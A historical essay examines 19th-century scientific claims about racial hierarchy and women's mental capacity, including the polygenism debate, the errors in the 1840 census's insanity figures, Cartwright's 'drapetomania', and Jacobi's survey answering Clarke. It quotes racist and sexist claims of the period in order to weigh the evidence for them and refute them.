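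Unlike Prichard, who worked mainly from other people's reports, Bachman had bred animals himself. He wrote that he had obtained more hybrids than anyone else in the country, partly from his own crosses and partly from other breeders. All were sterile except those of the China goose and the common goose, which were fertile for a time. He concluded that crosses between two species could not found a new race, and that because crosses between human races plainly could, those races must be varieties of one species.

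Morton complained that Bachman rejected all his authorities. If naturalists such as Buffon were not to be believed, he wrote, "we may as well reject all human testimony at once". When Bachman questioned whether the two kinds of camel were separate species, Morton replied that the best zoologists said they were, and that this was enough for him. Bachman had taken the opposite view in his book, written before Morton's letter. He argued that a man who relies on printed authorities can find "so-called facts" for almost any theory. He had even avoided rereading Prichard, whom he admired, so as not to slip into Prichard's way of thinking.

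Still, Morton and Bachman differed less in their evidence than in their conclusions. Morton cited a Belgian list of 24 crosses among swans, geese and ducks, of which all but three were sterile. One of the three was the cross between the China goose and the common goose, which Bachman had also found to be fertile. Both men agreed that fertile hybrids were rare, but they disagreed about whether rare exceptions undermined the rule that hybrids are sterile. Biologists now know of many more exceptions, including new species that began as hybrids, so Morton was right on this point, though it didn't help his case much, for the reasons already given.

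Bachman's arguments about variation were stronger. He noted that cabbage, colewort and cauliflower all descended from a small weed on the cliffs of England. He argued that domestic animals of a single species differed more than people did, sometimes even in the number of bones in the spine, whereas the human races had the same bones, teeth, length of pregnancy and lifespan. He also objected that polygenists compared only the most different peoples. He asked for drawings of the peoples between West Africans and Arabs, where he expected the supposed boundary to gradually disappear.

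Agassiz had a reasonable reply to the comparison with farm animals. Breeders choose which animals to mate, and he thought this did far more than climate to make and preserve breeds, but nobody had bred the human races. Monogenists could show that large differences arise within a species, but they had no good account of how this happened without a breeder until Darwin offered one. Anyone summarizing the evidence honestly in 1855 would have said that a single origin fitted it better than separate origins, and that nobody knew how the races had come to differ.

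Bachman still rejected racial equality. He wrote that nature had stamped Africans with "permanent marks of inferiority" and that their history proved them unable to govern themselves. He said Scripture set out the duties of masters and servants. He warned polygenists that if they degraded their servants below other human beings, enemies of slavery could accuse slaveholders of selfishness.

Alexander von Humboldt, the Prussian naturalist and explorer, was the most famous scientist to reject both polygenism and the ranking of races. In the first volume of *Cosmos* (1845), his survey of the physical world, he argued that geographers had found more and more intermediate skin colours and skull shapes, and that Tiedemann's work on brains had removed many supposed contrasts between races. He also rejected "the depressing assumption of superior and inferior races of men". He wrote that some peoples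 were more civilised than others, but that none was nobler by nature and all were equally meant for freedom. His anatomical evidence supported a single origin better than it supported equality, since groups with one origin can still differ in ability. But the burden of proof was on those who claimed that races did differ in ability, and Humboldt was right that none of them had produced good evidence.

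### How far the experts agreed

| | Origin of the races | Inborn ranking | Slavery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morton | Several | Yes | Preferred gradual emancipation |
| Agassiz | Several | Yes | Declined to discuss it |
| Nott | Several | Yes | Defended it |
| Bachman | One | Yes | Defended it |
| Prichard | One | No fixed ranking | Opposed it |
| Humboldt | One | No | Condemned it |

Nobody polled scientists on these questions in the 1850s, so historians rely on books, letters and the records of learned societies. People who wrote books about race may have held stronger views than colleagues who did not.

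There was no consensus that the races had separate origins. In America the doctrine was strong among the few men who specialised in ethnology, but other naturalists rejected it. The Yale geologist James Dwight Dana argued in 1857 that the fertility of mixed marriages showed mankind to be one species. In Britain, Prichard's followers dominated the Ethnological Society of London, and supporters of separate origins had no comparable body until 1863. In Germany, the physiologist Rudolf Wagner defended descent from a single couple at a congress in Göttingen in 1854, and the zoologist Carl Vogt ridiculed him in print the next year. The printed disputes are good evidence that scientists in all three countries disagreed, but historians can say much less about what share took each side.

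Many more experts believed in a ranking of races than in separate origins, and they included both polygenists and monogenists. Mitchell writes that many naturalists and anatomists of the period shared the assumptions needed to explain intelligence by racial differences in brain size. There is fairly good evidence that a large majority of American writers on the subject believed in a ranking. In Britain the anatomist Robert Knox taught in 1850 that race determined almost everything in history. Prichard's followers more often attributed differences to circumstances, though most of them thought Europeans more advanced. In Germany the physician Carl Gustav Carus ranked the races by ability in 1849, relying partly on Morton's skulls. Humboldt disagreed, as did the philosopher Theodor Waitz, who argued in 1859 that nobody had shown any people to be incapable of civilisation. Most published experts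 in Britain and Germany probably believed in a ranking too, but the evidence is thinner.

Experts were divided, largely by country, on whether Africans were fit for slavery. Morton believed in racial hierarchy, but Armstrong-Fumero reports that in an unpublished diary of the 1830s he preferred gradual emancipation to Britain's sweeping abolition. William Stanton argued in his history *The Leopard's Spots* (1960) that the white South largely rejected polygenism because it conflicted with the Bible, which already gave slaveholders a defence of slavery. In Britain, which had abolished slavery in its colonies in the 1830s, few men of science defended it openly. German scientists had less reason to write about slavery, so Humboldt's condemnation is weak evidence of what his colleagues thought.

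The answer also depends on whom one counts. Three of the four Americans in the table believed in separate origins, but neither of the two Europeans did. All four Americans ranked the races, and including Knox and Carus would add two Europeans who did too. The table lists prominent figures, not a sample, but an assistant that counted experts in 1855 would have had the same problem with a longer list. If it counted only Americans who wrote on ethnology, it could have reported that most experts favoured separate origins. Counting all naturalists would have revealed a dispute, and adding professors of theology and languages would probably have produced a majority for a single origin.

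Credentials would not have settled who belonged on the list. Gliddon had no scientific training, while Morton himself placed Bachman in "the front rank" of American zoology. Morton also called the English anatomist Richard Owen the heir of Cuvier, although Owen disagreed with Morton about fertile hybrids. Someone who followed the most eminent scientist alive would probably have chosen Humboldt, who rejected any ranking of races, while someone who followed the leading authority on human skulls would have chosen Morton.

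## Insanity statistics and plantation medicine, 1840–1855

Anyone who could add and subtract could check the best-known figures on race and insanity, whereas choosing between Humboldt and Morton took some knowledge of anatomy. The figures came from the 1840 US census, which for the first time counted the "insane and idiots" (people with mental illness or severe intellectual disability) and listed Black and white people separately. The printed returns listed one in 144.5 Black people in the free states as insane or an "idiot", compared with one in 1,558 in the slave states. The rates for white people were nearly the same in the free and slave states, at one in 995 and one in 945.

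On these figures, Black northerners were about eleven times as likely to be insane as Black southerners, most of whom were slaves. Government officials had collected the numbers from house to house, and according to the title page, the State Department had corrected them. In June 1843 the *Southern Literary Messenger* used them to predict that general emancipation would "eventually prove fatal to the emancipated race" (Kevin Shupe, Library of Virginia, 2020). Edward Jarvis, a Massachusetts physician who specialised in insanity, had also believed them at first. In September 1842 he suggested in a Boston medical journal that slavery might spare people some of the strain of directing their own lives. By November he had started publishing corrections.

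### Checking the returns town by town

Some of the state figures had made Jarvis suspicious. In Maine, one Black person in 14 was supposedly insane. New Jersey had the lowest rate in the North, yet its rate was more than double that of Delaware, the neighboring slave state. For *Insanity among the Coloured Population of the Free States* (1844), Jarvis went back to the figures for individual towns and compared the number of Black residents with the number of Black people listed as insane. The figures showed four insane Black people but no Black residents in Limerick, Maine, and six insane out of a Black population of three in Dresden.

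The largest error was in Worcester, Massachusetts, where the census listed 133 insane Black people living at public expense. Jarvis knew that these were the white patients of the state hospital. Even a reader who had never heard of the hospital could have seen that something was wrong, because the town had only 151 Black residents and 36 of them were under ten, so at least 18 of the 133 would have had to be under ten. Without the Worcester patients, the Massachusetts total falls from 200 to 67, and the rate among the state's 8,669 Black residents falls from one in 43 to one in 129.

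This method finds an error only where a town's count of insane Black people exceeds its count of Black residents. Three white patients entered in the wrong column would not stand out in a town with fifty Black residents, so Jarvis must have missed many mistakes. The method is also of almost no use for the South, where most counties had large Black populations.

### Two memorials to Congress

John C. Calhoun became Secretary of State in 1844 and was responsible for the census. On 18 April that year, during the dispute over Texas, he cited it in a letter to the British envoy, Richard Pakenham. Calhoun wrote that Black people in the states that had abolished slavery had "sunk into vice and pauperism". He claimed that one in 96 of them was deaf, blind, insane or an "idiot", or one in six if paupers and prisoners were included. According to Nott, Morton's skulls also proved useful in the Texas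 dispute.

James McCune Smith, a physician trained in Glasgow, wrote a reply on behalf of a mass meeting of Black New Yorkers, who sent it to the Senate. The memorial, now known as *Protest Against Racism*, lists 115 northern towns where the census reported 186 insane Black people but no Black residents. Smith added the Worcester patients and, in other towns, the number of insane Black people reported in excess of Black residents. In total, he struck out 346 of the 1,199 insane Black people reported in the free states.

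That left a rate of about one in 200, still far above the southern figure, so Smith also looked for independent counts. The physician in charge of Maine's asylum told him that the state had fewer than five insane Black people, but the census listed 94. New York's asylum on Blackwell's Island held 17 Black patients, or about one for every thousand Black residents of the county. Asylum counts leave out people whose families kept them at home, but for the census to be right, they would have to leave out most insane Black people.

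Smith also answered the claim that free Black people were in decline. The annual death rate among Black residents fell from one in 21 in New York and one in 17 in Philadelphia in 1820 to one in 40 in both cities by 1843. His comparison of ages was weaker. He noted that 22.68 per cent of free Black northerners were over 36, compared with only 15.49 per cent of slaves, and took this as a sign of better health. But a population with many births has a larger share of children however healthy its adults are, and Smith noted that the slave population was growing faster.

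Later that year the American Statistical Association sent Congress its own memorial, written by Jarvis and two colleagues. They had compared the original handwritten returns for Massachusetts with the printed volumes. The official in Worcester listed 133 Black lunatics in the household of the hospital's superintendent on one page, but wrote on another that no Black people lived there. In the town of Pepperell an official correctly recorded 15 insane white people. A clerk's summary listed all 15 as Black, and the printed edition listed them as white again. The committee blamed the printers for a large share of the errors.

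The Massachusetts Medical Society gathered the best evidence about what had gone wrong. Its members asked at almost every house in the state where the census had recorded an insane, blind or deaf Black person. Nearly every household said it had no such person, but most had a white person with one of these conditions whom the census had not reported.

The committee also found absurd figures in parts of the census unrelated to race. The census counted 63,647 shops, trading houses and lumber yards but only 35,963 men working in them. It listed 25 pupils in the public schools of Gorham, Maine, but 1,160 pupils there at public expense. The compilers had noticed some implausible returns, and left the tanneries of seven southern counties out of the totals because they had processed too few hides. But they did not exclude the returns from towns listed with more insane Black people than Black residents.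 The committee thought it would have been "far better to have had no census at all", and asked Congress to correct this one or disown it.

### The official defence

The former president John Quincy Adams, by then a member of the House, presented several petitions about errors in the census. Calhoun first replied that nobody had found any "gross or material errors". When Congress insisted, he gave the review to William Weaver, who had supervised the census. Asking Weaver to check his own work was a problem regardless of the fact that he was also a slaveholder.

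Weaver reported in January 1845 and, according to the Library of Virginia, admitted the Worcester mistake. The critics had listed 79 places with more insane Black people than Black residents, and he found that they had misread the numbers for 11. In most of the others, he said, the extra people were probably "wanderers and vagrants". He argued that any remaining errors were as likely to be on one side as the other, and so would roughly cancel out.

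Random errors cancel out when the two groups are about the same size, but the free states had 56 white residents for every Black one. Suppose that one person in every thousand was insane, whatever their race, and that officials put one in ten patients of each race in the wrong column. About 17 of the North's 172 insane Black people would then move to the white column, where they would make little difference. But about 956 white patients would move to the Black column, raising the Black rate to one in 155, close to the printed rate of one in 144.5. The table repeats the calculation for individual states, using the populations that Jarvis gives.

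| State | White residents per Black resident | Printed rate among Black residents | Expected rate with one patient in ten misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | 528 | 1 in 28 | 1 in 19 |
| Maine | 369 | 1 in 14 | 1 in 26 |
| Ohio | 87 | 1 in 105 | 1 in 105 |
| Massachusetts | 84 | 1 in 43 | 1 in 107 |
| New York | 48 | 1 in 257 | 1 in 177 |
| New Jersey | 16 | 1 in 297 | 1 in 397 |
| Missouri | 5.4 | 1 in 879 | 1 in 694 |
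| Virginia | 1.5 | 1 in 1,309 | 1 in 954 |
| Louisiana | 0.8 | 1 in 4,310 | 1 in 1,019 |

The fit is rough, and nobody knows what share of patients officials misplaced. But the printed rates mostly fall as the Black share of the population rises, as they would if officials had entered white patients in the column for Black patients. Freedom cannot explain the difference between Missouri and Louisiana, because most Black residents of both states were enslaved. Louisiana's rate is too low for misplaced patients to explain, and its officials probably missed many people. They seem to have missed white people too, since they recorded only 55 insane among more than 158,000 white residents.

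Congress never corrected the figures, but it asked Jarvis and other statisticians for advice on the 1850 census, which recorded free people individually by name. Southern newspapers reprinted Weaver's report, and the *Charleston Mercury* announced that he had "utterly demolished" the critics. Harriet Beecher Stowe complained in the 1850s that the false returns still stood. In 1855 a reader could find the figures in an official government volume and the refutation in a medical journal and a Senate document. A reader who trusted official statistics would have reached the wrong answer, while one who trusted specialists in insanity would probably have followed Jarvis to the right one, though not in September 1842.

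### Cartwright's report of 1851

The census had seemed to show that freedom drove Black people mad. Samuel Cartwright, a New Orleans physician with more than thirty years of practice, argued that freedom made them ill for physiological reasons. The Medical Association of Louisiana had appointed him to prepare *Report on the diseases and physical peculiarities of the negro race*, which he presented to the association in March 1851. The *New Orleans Medical and Surgical Journal* printed it in May.

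Much of the report covers ordinary illnesses. In the *De Bow's Review* version, transcribed by Altonen in *The North South Perspective*, Cartwright advises warm houses, blankets and fires to prevent pneumonia. He also describes patients with pale gums and thin blood whose pulse jumped from 80 or 90 beats a minute to 130 or 140 when they climbed stairs. A doctor today would suspect severe anaemia and check for a poor diet or hookworm, a parasite later found to be common in the South. Cartwright observed the signs carefully but decided that the disease was in the mind, and blamed it on bad management by masters and the patients' fear that somebody had poisoned or bewitched them.

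Cartwright also claimed that a disease made slaves run away. He named it drapetomania, from the Greek words for a runaway slave and for madness, and admitted that it was "unknown to our medical authorities". In the extracts published as *Diseases and Peculiarities of the Negro Race*, he blamed masters who treated slaves as equals and masters who treated them cruelly. His remedy was to feed and house slaves well and keep them submissive. He reported that slaveholders along the Pennsylvania border favoured whipping slaves who were sulky "without cause".

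Cartwright's evidence for drapetomania was thin. He relied on his memory of which masters had lost slaves in Virginia, where he grew up, and Maryland, where he studied, and he gave no numbers. He also claimed that the biblical name Canaan meant "submissive knee-bender" and that Black people's knees were naturally more bent than those of others. The disease's only symptoms were running away and, sometimes, a sulky mood beforehand, so no examination could show that a runaway did not have it. Because he said that both harsh and lenient masters could cause it, no escape could count against his theory.

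Cartwright described a second new disease, dysaesthesia aethiopica, whose victims, he said, were drowsy and careless, broke their tools and seemed not to feel punishment. Overseers called it "rascality". Slaves who did not want to work without pay would have behaved in much the same way. He said that nearly all free Black people had the disease unless a white person took charge of them. For slaves he prescribed washing, oiling the skin, slapping the oil in with a leather strap, and hard labour outdoors.

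Cartwright based this treatment on a theory about the lungs. He believed that Black people naturally took in too little oxygen, partly because they slept with their faces covered and rebreathed the same air. He thought this made their blood dark and stale, which dulled the brain, and that slavery was good for their minds because forced labour made them breathe deeply. He offered no blood measurements to support this. In the same report, he complained that many slaves lived in draughty wooden houses with too few fires and blankets, which is a simpler explanation for the covered faces.

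He did measure lungs with a spirometer, a recently invented device that records how much air a person can breathe in and out. As Proto (2022) reports, he found that enslaved people had 20 per cent less lung capacity than white people and attributed this to race, without considering what slavery did to their health. Even an accurate measurement could not have told him which explanation was right. (Lung-function formulas still adjusted for race in 2022.)

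### How physicians received it

The report's first critics included southern doctors. Erasmus Fenner, the New Orleans editor of *Southern Medical Reports*, had urged Cartwright to write it but regretted that it cited so few authorities. In *The Diseases and Physical Peculiarities of the Negro Race*, a short reply that Fenner printed, Cartwright acknowledged that some readers were inclined to call his facts "a farrago of nonsense". He said these readers had never studied comparative anatomy.

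As proof, Cartwright cited famous names. He quoted Malpighi and Meckel on the colour of the blood and brain, and cited Soemmerring, Cuvier and Morton on brain size. Some of these men had been dead for more than a century. When Prichard and the London anatomist Robert Todd pointed out that Soemmerring had dissected three Black people without finding darker brains, Cartwright answered that disease must have whitened them, and he dismissed both critics as British abolitionists. His reply does not mention drapetomania, his new disease, and none of his authorities had written about it. They supported some of his anatomy but gave no evidence that a darker brain thinks less well.

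Southern editors kept the report in print. *De Bow's Review*, a commercial magazine popular with planters, ran it in instalments in 1851. It also printed a letter in which Cartwright urged Daniel Webster, then Secretary of State, to use such findings to quiet northern consciences about slavery. UNC Libraries' *Etiology and Genetics* describes a version published in August 1854 in *The Georgia Blister and Critic*, a medical monthly. According to AAIHS's *Slavery and Disability Discourse*, Cartwright caught the attention of many white southerners, but we can't tell from the reprints how many southern doctors ever diagnosed a runaway with drapetomania.

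Northerners usually ridiculed the theory. Face2Face Africa mentions an 1855 issue of the *Buffalo Medical Journal* that made fun of it, and in 1856 the journalist Frederick Law Olmsted pointed out that white indentured servants had often run away too. The word "drapetomania" survived in the 1914 edition of Stedman's medical dictionary, but as a general term for an uncontrollable impulse to wander, so the entry is poor evidence that doctors had accepted Cartwright's disease.

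The historian Christopher Willoughby argues in *Running away from Drapetomania* (2014), a conference paper, that Cartwright was more than a "racist quack", because he used the newest methods of his day, pathological anatomy and medical statistics, and wrote about major plantation diseases such as cholera and dysentery. Cartwright had professional standing, although drapetomania, which he named, was outside ordinary medicine. Some later accounts exaggerate his standing. PBS's *Diseases and Peculiarities of the Negro Race* calls him a doctor from the University of Louisiana, where he never held a post.

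Other southern doctors shared parts of Cartwright's approach. In *On the Susceptibility of the Caucasian and African Races* (1849), E. M. Pendleton of Georgia compared the rates of different diseases among Black and white people, and of miscarriages among enslaved and free women. Such counts could be useful, but they could not separate the effects of race from those of slavery, because nearly all the Black patients were enslaved. *Negro and the Southern Physician*, a history of medical attitudes from 1800 to 1860, notes that some doctors thought dirt-eating was peculiar to Black people because of their mental constitution. Like Cartwright, these doctors gave mental causes for what may have been hunger or anaemia.

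### What medical students learned about race

Willoughby finds in *Masters of Health* that racist ideas were a basic part of medical knowledge in both northern and southern schools. Many founders and early professors promoted polygenism and trained students to collect and measure skulls from around the world. Cartwright's teacher in Kentucky, Charles Caldwell, had argued in 1830 that the races had separate origins. This history casts doubt on Cartwright's complaint that northern textbooks contained "not a syllable" on how the races differed and that southern schools simply copied them.

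Cartwright's complaint may still have been accurate in a narrow sense, because he wanted special textbooks and courses on treating Black patients, and most schools had neither. Even so, students could come to believe that the races were unequal from anatomy lectures and skull collections. Cartwright also had a reason to exaggerate the gap, since he was arguing that southern schools could attract more students by filling it.

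The schools' practice contradicted much of what they taught. According to Willoughby, students dissected the stolen corpses of Black people and experimented on slaves. This made sense as medical training only if the anatomy they learned also applied to white patients, a likeness that Cartwright denied.

Northern students could be as hostile as southern ones. In 1850 Harvard's medical school admitted three Black students, including the writer Martin Delany. Most of their classmates objected to sitting with them, though a minority defended them. The faculty told the three not to return after the winter term. The doctors who laughed at drapetomania had trained at schools like this one. Their laughter was good evidence against Cartwright's diagnosis, but a reader could not assume that they also rejected the belief that Black people were inferior.

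## Medical claims about women's capacity, 1840s–1870s

The Harvard medical students who objected to Black classmates in 1850 also objected that winter to Harriot Hunt, a woman who had treated patients in Boston for fifteen years and asked only to attend the lectures. Professors elsewhere were already teaching that women's bodies made them unfit for such work. They said women had smaller brains and more delicate nerves, and that the womb and ovaries governed the rest of the body. The theory that study used up energy the reproductive organs needed became famous only in 1873.

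### What students read and heard

*Principles of Human Physiology* (1842), by the English physiologist William Carpenter, was a standard textbook in Britain and America. Carpenter held that women had purer feelings than men but, with a few exceptions, weaker intellects. He thought they noticed things more quickly but could not keep up hard mental work for as long, and that their feelings were stronger than their wills. He had not measured anyone's reasoning. Few of the women around him had ever had the chance to study anything difficult for long, so he could not have known whether they lacked capacity or practice.

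Anatomists had at least weighed brains, and in the 1840s John Reid of Edinburgh found that women's averaged about 44½ ounces and men's a little over 50. But women also have smaller bodies, and Tiedemann had remarked in 1836 that a woman's brain was usually larger than a man's in proportion to her body. That comparison is also flawed, because small animals tend to have large brains for their size. A sparrow's brain, for example, is a bigger share of its body than a person's. Neither comparison could show how well women thought. John Stuart Mill pointed out in 1869 that if size alone determined intelligence, whales would be far cleverer than people. It was about 1900 before the London statistician Alice Lee compared skull size with known ability.

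Doctors believed that women's nerves were finer and more excitable than men's. They inferred this from behaviour such as weeping and fainting, since nobody had found any difference in the nerves themselves. They used this belief to connect the womb with the mind, supposing that an irritated organ could disturb distant parts of the body through the nerves.

Charles Meigs (1847), in *Lecture on Some of the Distinctive Characteristics of the Female*, told his students that a woman's reproductive organs acted through the nerves on her heart, mind and soul as well as her body. He said that the ovary makes the germ from which every new life begins, and called it woman's "dominant organ". He asked whether it might sometimes become "a disturbing radiator in her economy", and expected the students to answer yes. Meigs was professor of obstetrics at Jefferson Medical College in Philadelphia, and also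 denied that doctors carried childbed fever from patient to patient.

Meigs was right that the ovaries are essential to reproduction, but this doesn't show that they limit a woman's thinking. The German pathologist Rudolf Virchow made a larger claim in 1848, crediting the ovaries with everything from the lustre of a woman's hair to her fidelity. The New York physician Mary Putnam Jacobi quotes him in *The Question of Rest for Women During Menstruation* (1877), along with an 1873 reply by a French doctor named Puech. Puech had found that women who lacked ovaries, or had lost them to surgery, kept the qualities that Virchow attributed to the ovaries.

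A line from Meigs's lecture, "a head almost too small for intellect but just big enough for love", is often misused. It describes a statue, the Venus de Medici, which he contrasted with the Apollo Belvedere, and does not report anything he had measured. He considered the statue a perfect example of the female form, so the line does show what he thought of women.

Meigs's main evidence that women's minds were different came from history. He said women had led no armies, written no *Iliad*, and produced nothing like Newton's *Principia* or Laplace's *Mécanique Céleste*, the great works on planetary motion. But Émilie du Châtelet had translated the *Principia* into French with her own commentary, and Mary Somerville had published an English account of Laplace's book in 1831. Both tasks required mastering the mathematics. Meigs also said that women could not discern the courses of the planets.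 Caroline Herschel had discovered several comets by then, and Maria Mitchell discovered another nine months after he spoke.

He did not consider that women's treatment could also explain why they had produced few great works, although he remarked in the same lecture that women were "still in a manner in bonds", with no political rights and with custom against them. Universities did not admit them either. Even if women had been exactly as able as men, such treatment would have left few great works by women. He treated the exceptions as special cases, saying that the writers Anne Dacier and Germaine de Staël had "male powers" and that a reigning queen was a political accident. His students asked to print the lecture, through a committee of five men from four states. Classes often made such requests as a compliment to their professors, so this one is only weak evidence that the students agreed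 with him.

Other doctors concentrated on menstruation. Edward Tilt, a London specialist, called it a "natural infirmity" in 1851 and estimated that it took up about seven of a woman's thirty fertile years, according to Jacobi. He said diseases of menstruation had been the great study of his life. A doctor with such a practice mostly saw ill women, so he could not learn from them how menstruation affected women who never consulted him.

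### Hunt, Blackwell and the Philadelphia college

Hunt first applied to Harvard in 1847. The university's governing body decided that admitting her would be inexpedient and gave no other explanation. She applied again in 1850, and the medical faculty voted to let her attend the lectures. The students passed resolutions of protest, which said that no woman of true delicacy would listen to medical subjects in the company of men and accused Hunt of being ready to unsex herself. The faculty asked her to withdraw, and she did.

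The students complained about modesty and did not claim that Hunt would be unable to follow the lectures. Meigs had also discussed modesty as if it were part of female anatomy, saying that immodest speech or action "unsexes and disgraces" a woman. The faculty's vote is evidence that some of the most eminent medical professors in Boston saw no decisive objection to teaching her. The vote would not have appeared in a count of medical schools that admitted women, because Harvard's policy stayed the same.

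After many medical schools had rejected Elizabeth Blackwell, Geneva Medical College in western New York put her application to its students, who apparently took it for a joke and voted yes. She graduated in January 1849 at the top of her class, the first woman to earn a medical degree in the United States. The dean, Charles Lee, praised her at the ceremony, but when he published his address he added a note saying that he would oppose admitting women in future because of the inconvenience. Geneva later refused Blackwell's sister Emily, who earned her degree in Cleveland in 1854.

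Blackwell's degree disproved the claim that no woman could do the work, though it could not show what the average woman could do, since Blackwell was unusually determined and had fought for her place. But a school deciding on one applicant did not need to know the average woman's ability. It could have let the applicant sit its examinations.

A group of Philadelphia reformers, many of them Quakers, founded the Female Medical College of Pennsylvania in 1850. Its first eight students graduated at the end of 1851. In 1858 the Philadelphia County Medical Society advised its members to have no professional dealings with the teachers or graduates of women's medical colleges. Doctors relied on colleagues for help with difficult cases. A woman doctor whose patient got worse could no longer count on getting a second opinion, so cautious patients had a reason to avoid her. Members who obeyed the society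 also lost the chance to see how competent she was.

The society repeated its position in 1867. Ann Preston, the dean of the college and one of its first graduates, replied that the society's members were obstructing women because of their sex, without having shown that the women were ignorant or incompetent.

Menstruation became a more common argument against women doctors in the following years. Jacobi quotes the Boston gynaecologist Horatio Storer, who accepted in 1868 that a few women might have the courage, skill and education for medicine. He still thought them unfit because of their "periodical infirmity", during which he considered life and limb less safe in their hands. In 1874 the Obstetrical Society of London decided almost unanimously against admitting women. Tilt justified the decision by saying that women could not bear the fatigue and anxiety of attending births. Midwives then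 attended a large share of British births, and the *British Medical Journal* said in the same volume that it would be impossible to do without them.

### How exclusion removed the evidence

Women barred from medical schools could not earn degrees, and without degrees they could not get hospital posts or join medical societies. They therefore treated fewer patients, had no access to hospital records and published little. Professors then took the lack of distinguished medical women as a sign that women were unsuited to medicine. But a school that admits no women will have no female graduates whether or not women are capable, so their absence was not evidence either way.

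Excluding women from the profession also affected what male doctors knew about women. They met most women as patients or relatives, and hardly ever as colleagues. Many patients were reluctant to discuss menstruation with a man, and those who did usually had a medical problem. Women with medical training were best placed to collect better evidence, because they could question healthy women and were more likely to get frank answers. In 1855 the United States had perhaps a few dozen such women, nearly all recent graduates. They had little money or laboratory space, and few colleagues who took them seriously.

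This had to change somewhat once women and their allies responded to exclusion by building colleges and hospitals for women. Jacobi graduated from the Philadelphia college in 1864 and later earned a second degree in Paris. Elizabeth Blackwell had opened an infirmary in New York in 1857 where women could gain hospital experience, and doctors connected with it later helped Jacobi with her research. The best early evidence against the medical case for exclusion therefore came from these institutions.

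### Clarke's theory of limited energy

Early in *Sex in Education* (1873), Edward Clarke, a Boston physician and former Harvard professor, wrote that no microscope had found any structure in a woman's brain that a man's lacked, and that intellectual power was "capable of equal development in both sexes". A reader who had thought women unfit for higher study because he believed Carpenter in the 1850s would now have had to give up that reason, though Clarke still wanted to restrict women's access to it.

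Experts often have good scientific grounds for changing their reasons for a conclusion. But if an argument fails and its defenders find another for the same conclusion, the new argument needs its own evidence. Clarke's argument went as follows.

1. The body has a limited supply of energy and cannot do two demanding things well at once.
2. In her teens, a girl needs a great deal of that energy to develop her reproductive organs and establish regular menstruation.
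3. Hard study draws energy to the brain at the same time.
4. The reproductive organs then develop badly, and the girl may become ill or sterile.

The first step gained credibility from physics. In the 1840s physicists established that energy can change form but cannot appear from nothing, and Herbert Spencer and others popularised the idea. Spencer had already argued in 1852 that mental development and fertility compete. But conservation of energy does not limit the body to a fixed supply, since a person who needs more energy can eat more. Boys also grow quickly in their teens. Modern measurements suggest that hard thinking raises the brain's energy use only slightly, which weakens the third step.

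Clarke recommended that girls study four or at most five hours a day, compared with six for boys, and that they rest from study and exercise every fourth week. Schools could still teach girls within these limits, but a college that taught men and women on one timetable could hardly follow his advice, and opponents of mixed colleges used his book effectively in their arguments.

Edward Clarke's clinical evidence was seven young women who had become ill. One was an actress and another a bookkeeper, so even on his account study had not harmed all of them. One had attended Vassar, a women's college in New York State, where he said she had fainted during gymnastics. Vassar's resident physician, Alida Avery, replied that the story did not fit the college's entry age or its rules on exercise. Clarke also defined education broadly enough to include a girl's whole manner of life, which made it easy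 to blame education for almost any illness she had at that age.

Even if Clarke described all seven cases accurately, they could not support his conclusion. Suppose study did no harm and one young woman in twenty suffered from illnesses of this kind. A doctor who had seen 300 former schoolgirls during his career would have met about fifteen with such an illness, and could have picked out seven. To test his theory, Clarke needed to know how many students stayed well and how many girls fell ill without studying, but he had neither number.

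The claims against women's higher education were of different ages and did not all have the same support.

| Claim | When it appeared | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| Women's brains are too small | Before the 1850s | Weighings, with no agreed allowance for body size |
| Women reason less well than men | Before the 1850s, including Carpenter and Meigs | General impressions and the lack of great works by women |
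| The ovaries govern body and mind | 1840s, in Meigs and Virchow | Their importance in reproduction |
| Menstruation is an infirmity | Before the 1850s; Tilt restated it in 1851 | Mostly women who were already ill |
| Menstruation makes women unsafe as doctors | Storer in 1868, Tilt in 1874 | The supposed infirmity |
| Study starves the reproductive organs | Clarke in 1873, with a precursor in Spencer's theory of 1852 | Seven cases |

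### Jacobi's survey

For its 1876 Boylston medical prize, Harvard asked whether women need mental and bodily rest during menstruation, a question arising from this dispute. According to Becker Medical Library, women in Cambridge who disliked Clarke's book urged Jacobi to enter. The judges gave her the prize without knowing who had written the essays. Harvard's medical school did not admit women until 1945.

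Jacobi opened by writing that people who study the limits on human powers usually look for a way round them, and accept a limit as hopeless only when it applies to a race, class or sex other than their own. Unlike Clarke, she then surveyed healthy women as well as sick ones. She had a thousand copies of a questionnaire printed, with sixteen questions about schooling, exercise, work, family illness and menstruation, and respondents did not have to sign it.

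She received 268 answers. Of these women, 94, or 35 per cent, said they had never had pain, discomfort or weakness during menstruation, and another 46 had only slight or occasional pain. Together these two groups make up 52 per cent of the total (the essay misprints this as 59). The other 128 had more serious trouble. Menstrual pain was therefore common but far from universal, and many women with pain went on working.

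She compared the women who had no pain with those who had pain. The figures below are percentages of those who answered each question, and the second column combines her groups of women with pain.

| | No pain | Some pain |
|---|---|---|
| Took the fuller school course, with Latin and higher mathematics | 55 | 43 |
| Continued studying to 22 or beyond | 16 | 9 |
| Exercised at least two hours a day in their school years | 57 | 47 |
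| Came from families in good health | 64 | 39 |
| Rested during menstruation, or needed to | 10 | 54 |

If Clarke's theory were right, the women who had studied most would have had the most pain. Jacobi found the reverse and concluded that a thorough education was associated with better menstrual health. This went beyond her evidence, because chance could account for the differences in pain between women with more and less education, and girls who were often ill may have left school early.

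The way she assembled the groups is also a problem. She classed 31 of the women with pain as having had very little education, and says she drew these cases from personal observation. She also says that working-class women rarely answered unless they were consulting a doctor, and that she kept such patients out of her tables of healthy women. Poorly educated women were therefore more likely to end up in the group with pain. Without those 31, the share of that group who had taken the fuller course rises to between 50 and 54 per cent, nearly the same as among women without pain. The survey gives no sign that study caused pain, but it doesn't show that study prevented it.

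The family histories differed much more, and that difference is harder to explain by chance. Still, three-quarters of the questionnaires never came back, and women with interesting medical histories may have been more willing to reply. Jacobi also said plainly that she could not tell whether rest prevented pain, because women generally began to rest only after the pain had started.

### Jacobi's measurements

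Doctors who recommended rest could cite one experiment. The French physician Rabuteau had measured a woman's urea, pulse and temperature and found that all three fell during menstruation. Doctors of the time took urea, a waste product from the breakdown of protein, as a gauge of how actively the body was working. But Rabuteau had studied only one woman, who was living quietly in a hospital.

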